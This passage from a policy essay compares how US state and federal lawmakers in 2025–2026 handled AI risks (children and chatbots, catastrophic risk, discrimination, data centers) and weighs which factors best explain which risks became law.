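New York followed a similar course. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. From January 2027, large developers will have 72 hours to report serious safety incidents. Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits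 of the largest developers, starting in 2028.

All three legislatures passed their laws on catastrophic risk before the Hugging Face breach became public, when that risk was still speculative by most definitions. The laws mainly require companies to provide information, which even people who want to wait for evidence have a reason to support.

The state laws then influenced Congress. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites lawyers who thought the first House draft drew on the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The later FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). California's SB 53 has the same thresholds in nearly the same words, so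 hearing transcripts alone would not reveal the source of that clause.

### Discrimination

The evidence that AI systems discriminate is strong, but it has not produced a lasting law in every state. Colorado passed a broad law, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring, lending and housing, to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. Companies that used such systems also had to assess the systems' effects and give people a way to appeal decisions.

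Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado law with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. They could not agree on how, so at a special session in August 2025 they postponed its start from February to June 2026. In his executive order that December, Trump cited the law as an example of a harmful state rule and said it might force AI models to produce false results. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department sided with the company. The next month the legislature replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. The new version drops the duty of care and relies on notices, explanations and a chance for human review.

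Opponents of the Colorado law argued that it was costly and vague, and that existing civil rights law already covered discrimination. They did not need to prove that AI systems are fair. SB 53 applies to a few very large developers, but the Colorado law also applied to hospitals, landlords, banks and ordinary employers, so it had opponents in every district.

Some rules narrower than Colorado's first attempt have become law. An amendment to Illinois's human rights law, effective January 2026, bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, and New York City requires bias audits of some hiring software. In March 2025, Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a broader bill resembling Colorado's.

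The parties' different ideas of AI bias, which also appear in news coverage, may have made it harder to agree on a law. The Trump administration objected to Colorado's AI law on the grounds that preventing unequal outcomes would itself make AI biased. More evidence about error rates would not resolve that dispute.

### Data centers

Opponents of data centers have had the most direct success, without going through a legislature. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, by CNBC's count. The industry lost nearly all of them, and its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to the news site Capital B. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

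The residents' evidence was of mixed quality. They can hear a turbine and see a field turn into a building site, but a higher electricity bill can have several causes, and a local vote doesn't require anyone to work out which ones are responsible. A local vote also lets the people who expect to be harmed decide, whereas in Congress they would need a committee chair to invite them to testify. The industry cannot easily lobby thousands of voters in private.

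The effect on national politics is harder to measure. In an NBC exit poll, a majority said that AI and data centers had mattered a great deal in deciding whom to vote for, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Because the question combined the two subjects, the result doesn't separate voters afraid of extinction from voters angry about a substation. Voters may also say that an issue mattered without having voted differently because of it.

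### What Congress had before it in December 2026

By early December, Congress had several serious proposals on advanced AI but had enacted none of them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most developed, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

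| Proposal | Main provision | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan's revision) | Transparency and outside reviews, without binding federal safety standards | Original bill in a House committee; revision has no Republican sponsor |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Approval before a developer can release an advanced model | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies, safety standards and liability | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
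| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | A permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence | Announced in September; not enacted |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | A duty to keep a means of shutdown | In a House committee |
| Hawley's liability plan | Developers liable for reckless design, users for reckless deployment | Announced in September |
| White House accord | Internal controls and outside audits | Voluntary agreement with companies |

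The SAFE AI draft most closely matches the concerns of the insiders who spoke out in September. It would let the Commerce Department's AI center limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. Emergency orders to halt a dangerous system would be available almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months, while models change every few months.

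WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence, which includes systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". The definition may be a weakness, because existing models already exceed most people at some mental tasks, and a court would have to decide how many tasks are enough to meet it.

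The voluntary White House accord is the only item in the table that companies have started to carry out. A federal task force gave developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, but nobody can sue a company for breaking the accord. That October, Schiff argued that competition makes self-regulation hard to sustain because a company that puts safety first risks falling behind, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

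The FRONTIER Act shows how politics can change a bill's text. The June draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. The version they introduced in July would have overridden state rules on catastrophic risk indefinitely. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the state laws would lose force immediately, while the federal system of outside reviewers would take years to build. In November Trahan proposed keeping any state law that protects people more than the federal one.

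The critics had asked for this change, but the November election explains it equally well. Democrats won both chambers, so Trahan no longer needed to offer Republicans as much to get a bill through the House. Obernolte, who had insisted on overriding state laws, had not signed on to the revision.

Companies also supply legislative text. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is under existing law. Legislators can reject such a draft, but it gives busy staff something to start from. Without the leak, a researcher who later found Anthropic's wording in a law would have had no way to trace it to the company.

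An Annenberg survey that Hendrix cites found that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Even with this support, getting a bill to a vote is difficult. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the House Science Committee had approved eleven AI bills in July and that none had reached the floor. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said, "I haven't seen a serious AI bill come to the floor yet."

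The new Democratic majorities will make AI legislation easier to pass, but it will still be difficult. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. If Trump, who has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", vetoed a bill, Congress would need two thirds of each chamber to override him. Even if every Democrat voted to override, about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would also be needed. Warnings of extinction have persuaded a handful of Republicans so far.

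### Which risks laws cover most and least

Four cases leave out most AI laws. AGORA, a much larger collection run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, contains hundreds of AI laws, bills and standards, most of them American, tagged by the risks they address. Researchers at the MIT AI Risk Repository have used a language model to sort these documents by the repository's own, more detailed list of risks. In their early results, security weaknesses, lack of transparency and governance failures were among the most covered risks, while the welfare of AI systems and the dangers of many AI agents interacting were among the least covered.

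The last of these looks like a serious omission after July 2026, when about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used a shared message board. But the rest of the ranking is harder to interpret. Almost any AI law, whether about biological weapons or rental applications, includes some transparency rule, so transparency would rank high even if legislators cared mainly about other things.

A count of documents also gives a study commission the same weight as a ban. The archive includes bills that never passed, and a state that copies another's law adds to the total without having assessed the risk on its own. To measure what testimony achieves, a researcher would need to record whether each document became law and what it requires, as well as which risks it mentions. Even then, Colorado's first law would count as a success for people worried about discrimination unless the researcher also recorded that the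 state had replaced it.

### Four explanations for four cases

The table compares the cases on four features that might explain why some risks lead to laws.

| Case | Strong evidence | Visible victims | Organized constituency | High cost to business | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children and chatbots | Yes, though causation is disputed | Yes | Yes, parents | Low for SB 243, high for AB 1064 | One law signed, one bill vetoed |
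| Catastrophic risk | Partial | None before July 2026 | Small but active | High for SB 1047, lower for later laws | One veto, then three state laws |
| Discrimination | Yes | Some | Advocates, but few victims | High in Colorado | Law delayed, then replaced |
| Data centers | Mixed | Yes | Yes, residents | High | Nearly every local measure went against the industry |

Of the possible explanations for which risks lead to laws, strength of evidence fits the record worst. The best-documented risk led to Colorado's law, which did not last long enough to take effect, while three states passed laws on the least-documented risk. The presence of a visible victim helps explain the chatbot laws and the Take It Down Act, but the frontier laws passed without one. Robert Williams's arrest led to new rules for Detroit's police but did not save Colorado's law.

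The presence of an organized constituency explains the outcomes better. Parents and residents were organized in the two cases where voters or legislators acted quickly, while rejected job applicants had little organization of their own. Catastrophic risk is hard to explain this way because few voters had organized around it in 2025, though nonprofits and researchers had. Counting those nonprofits and researchers as a constituency would solve the problem, but then civil rights groups should count too, and Colorado becomes the exception.

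Cost to business best explains the outcomes within these cases. SB 1047 failed and SB 53 passed, although both had the same author, went to the same governor and addressed the same danger. AB 1064 failed on the same day that SB 243 passed. New York's governor signed a law after its most expensive provision was removed, and Colorado kept only the cheaper parts of its own law. But cost does not explain the data center votes, where measures that could stop whole projects passed almost everywhere. The most likely reason is that the industry has more influence over legislators than over voters, who do not need its campaign money or draft bills.

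These comparisons are better evidence than the table as a whole, though other things changed along with the cost. Between SB 1047 and SB 53, California received an expert report, AI models improved, and legislators learned from the first bill's defeat. The cost estimates are also partly guesses, since companies have a reason to exaggerate them before a vote.

Four cases could also fit an explanation by luck. Suppose that each case has a simple yes-or-no result, and that a feature has nothing to do with the results, so that it matches each one only as often as a coin flip would. It would match all four with a probability of 1 in 16. With four such features to try, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is

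1 − (15/16)⁴ ≈ 23%

That is almost a one-in-four chance of finding an apparently perfect explanation among features that explain nothing. The real odds are worse because the results are not simple, the ratings depend on judgment, and the cases affect one another (Newsom, for instance, decided two of them). A more reliable test would take every AI bill introduced in the states over several years, including those no newspaper covered, and record the four features before looking up each bill's outcome.
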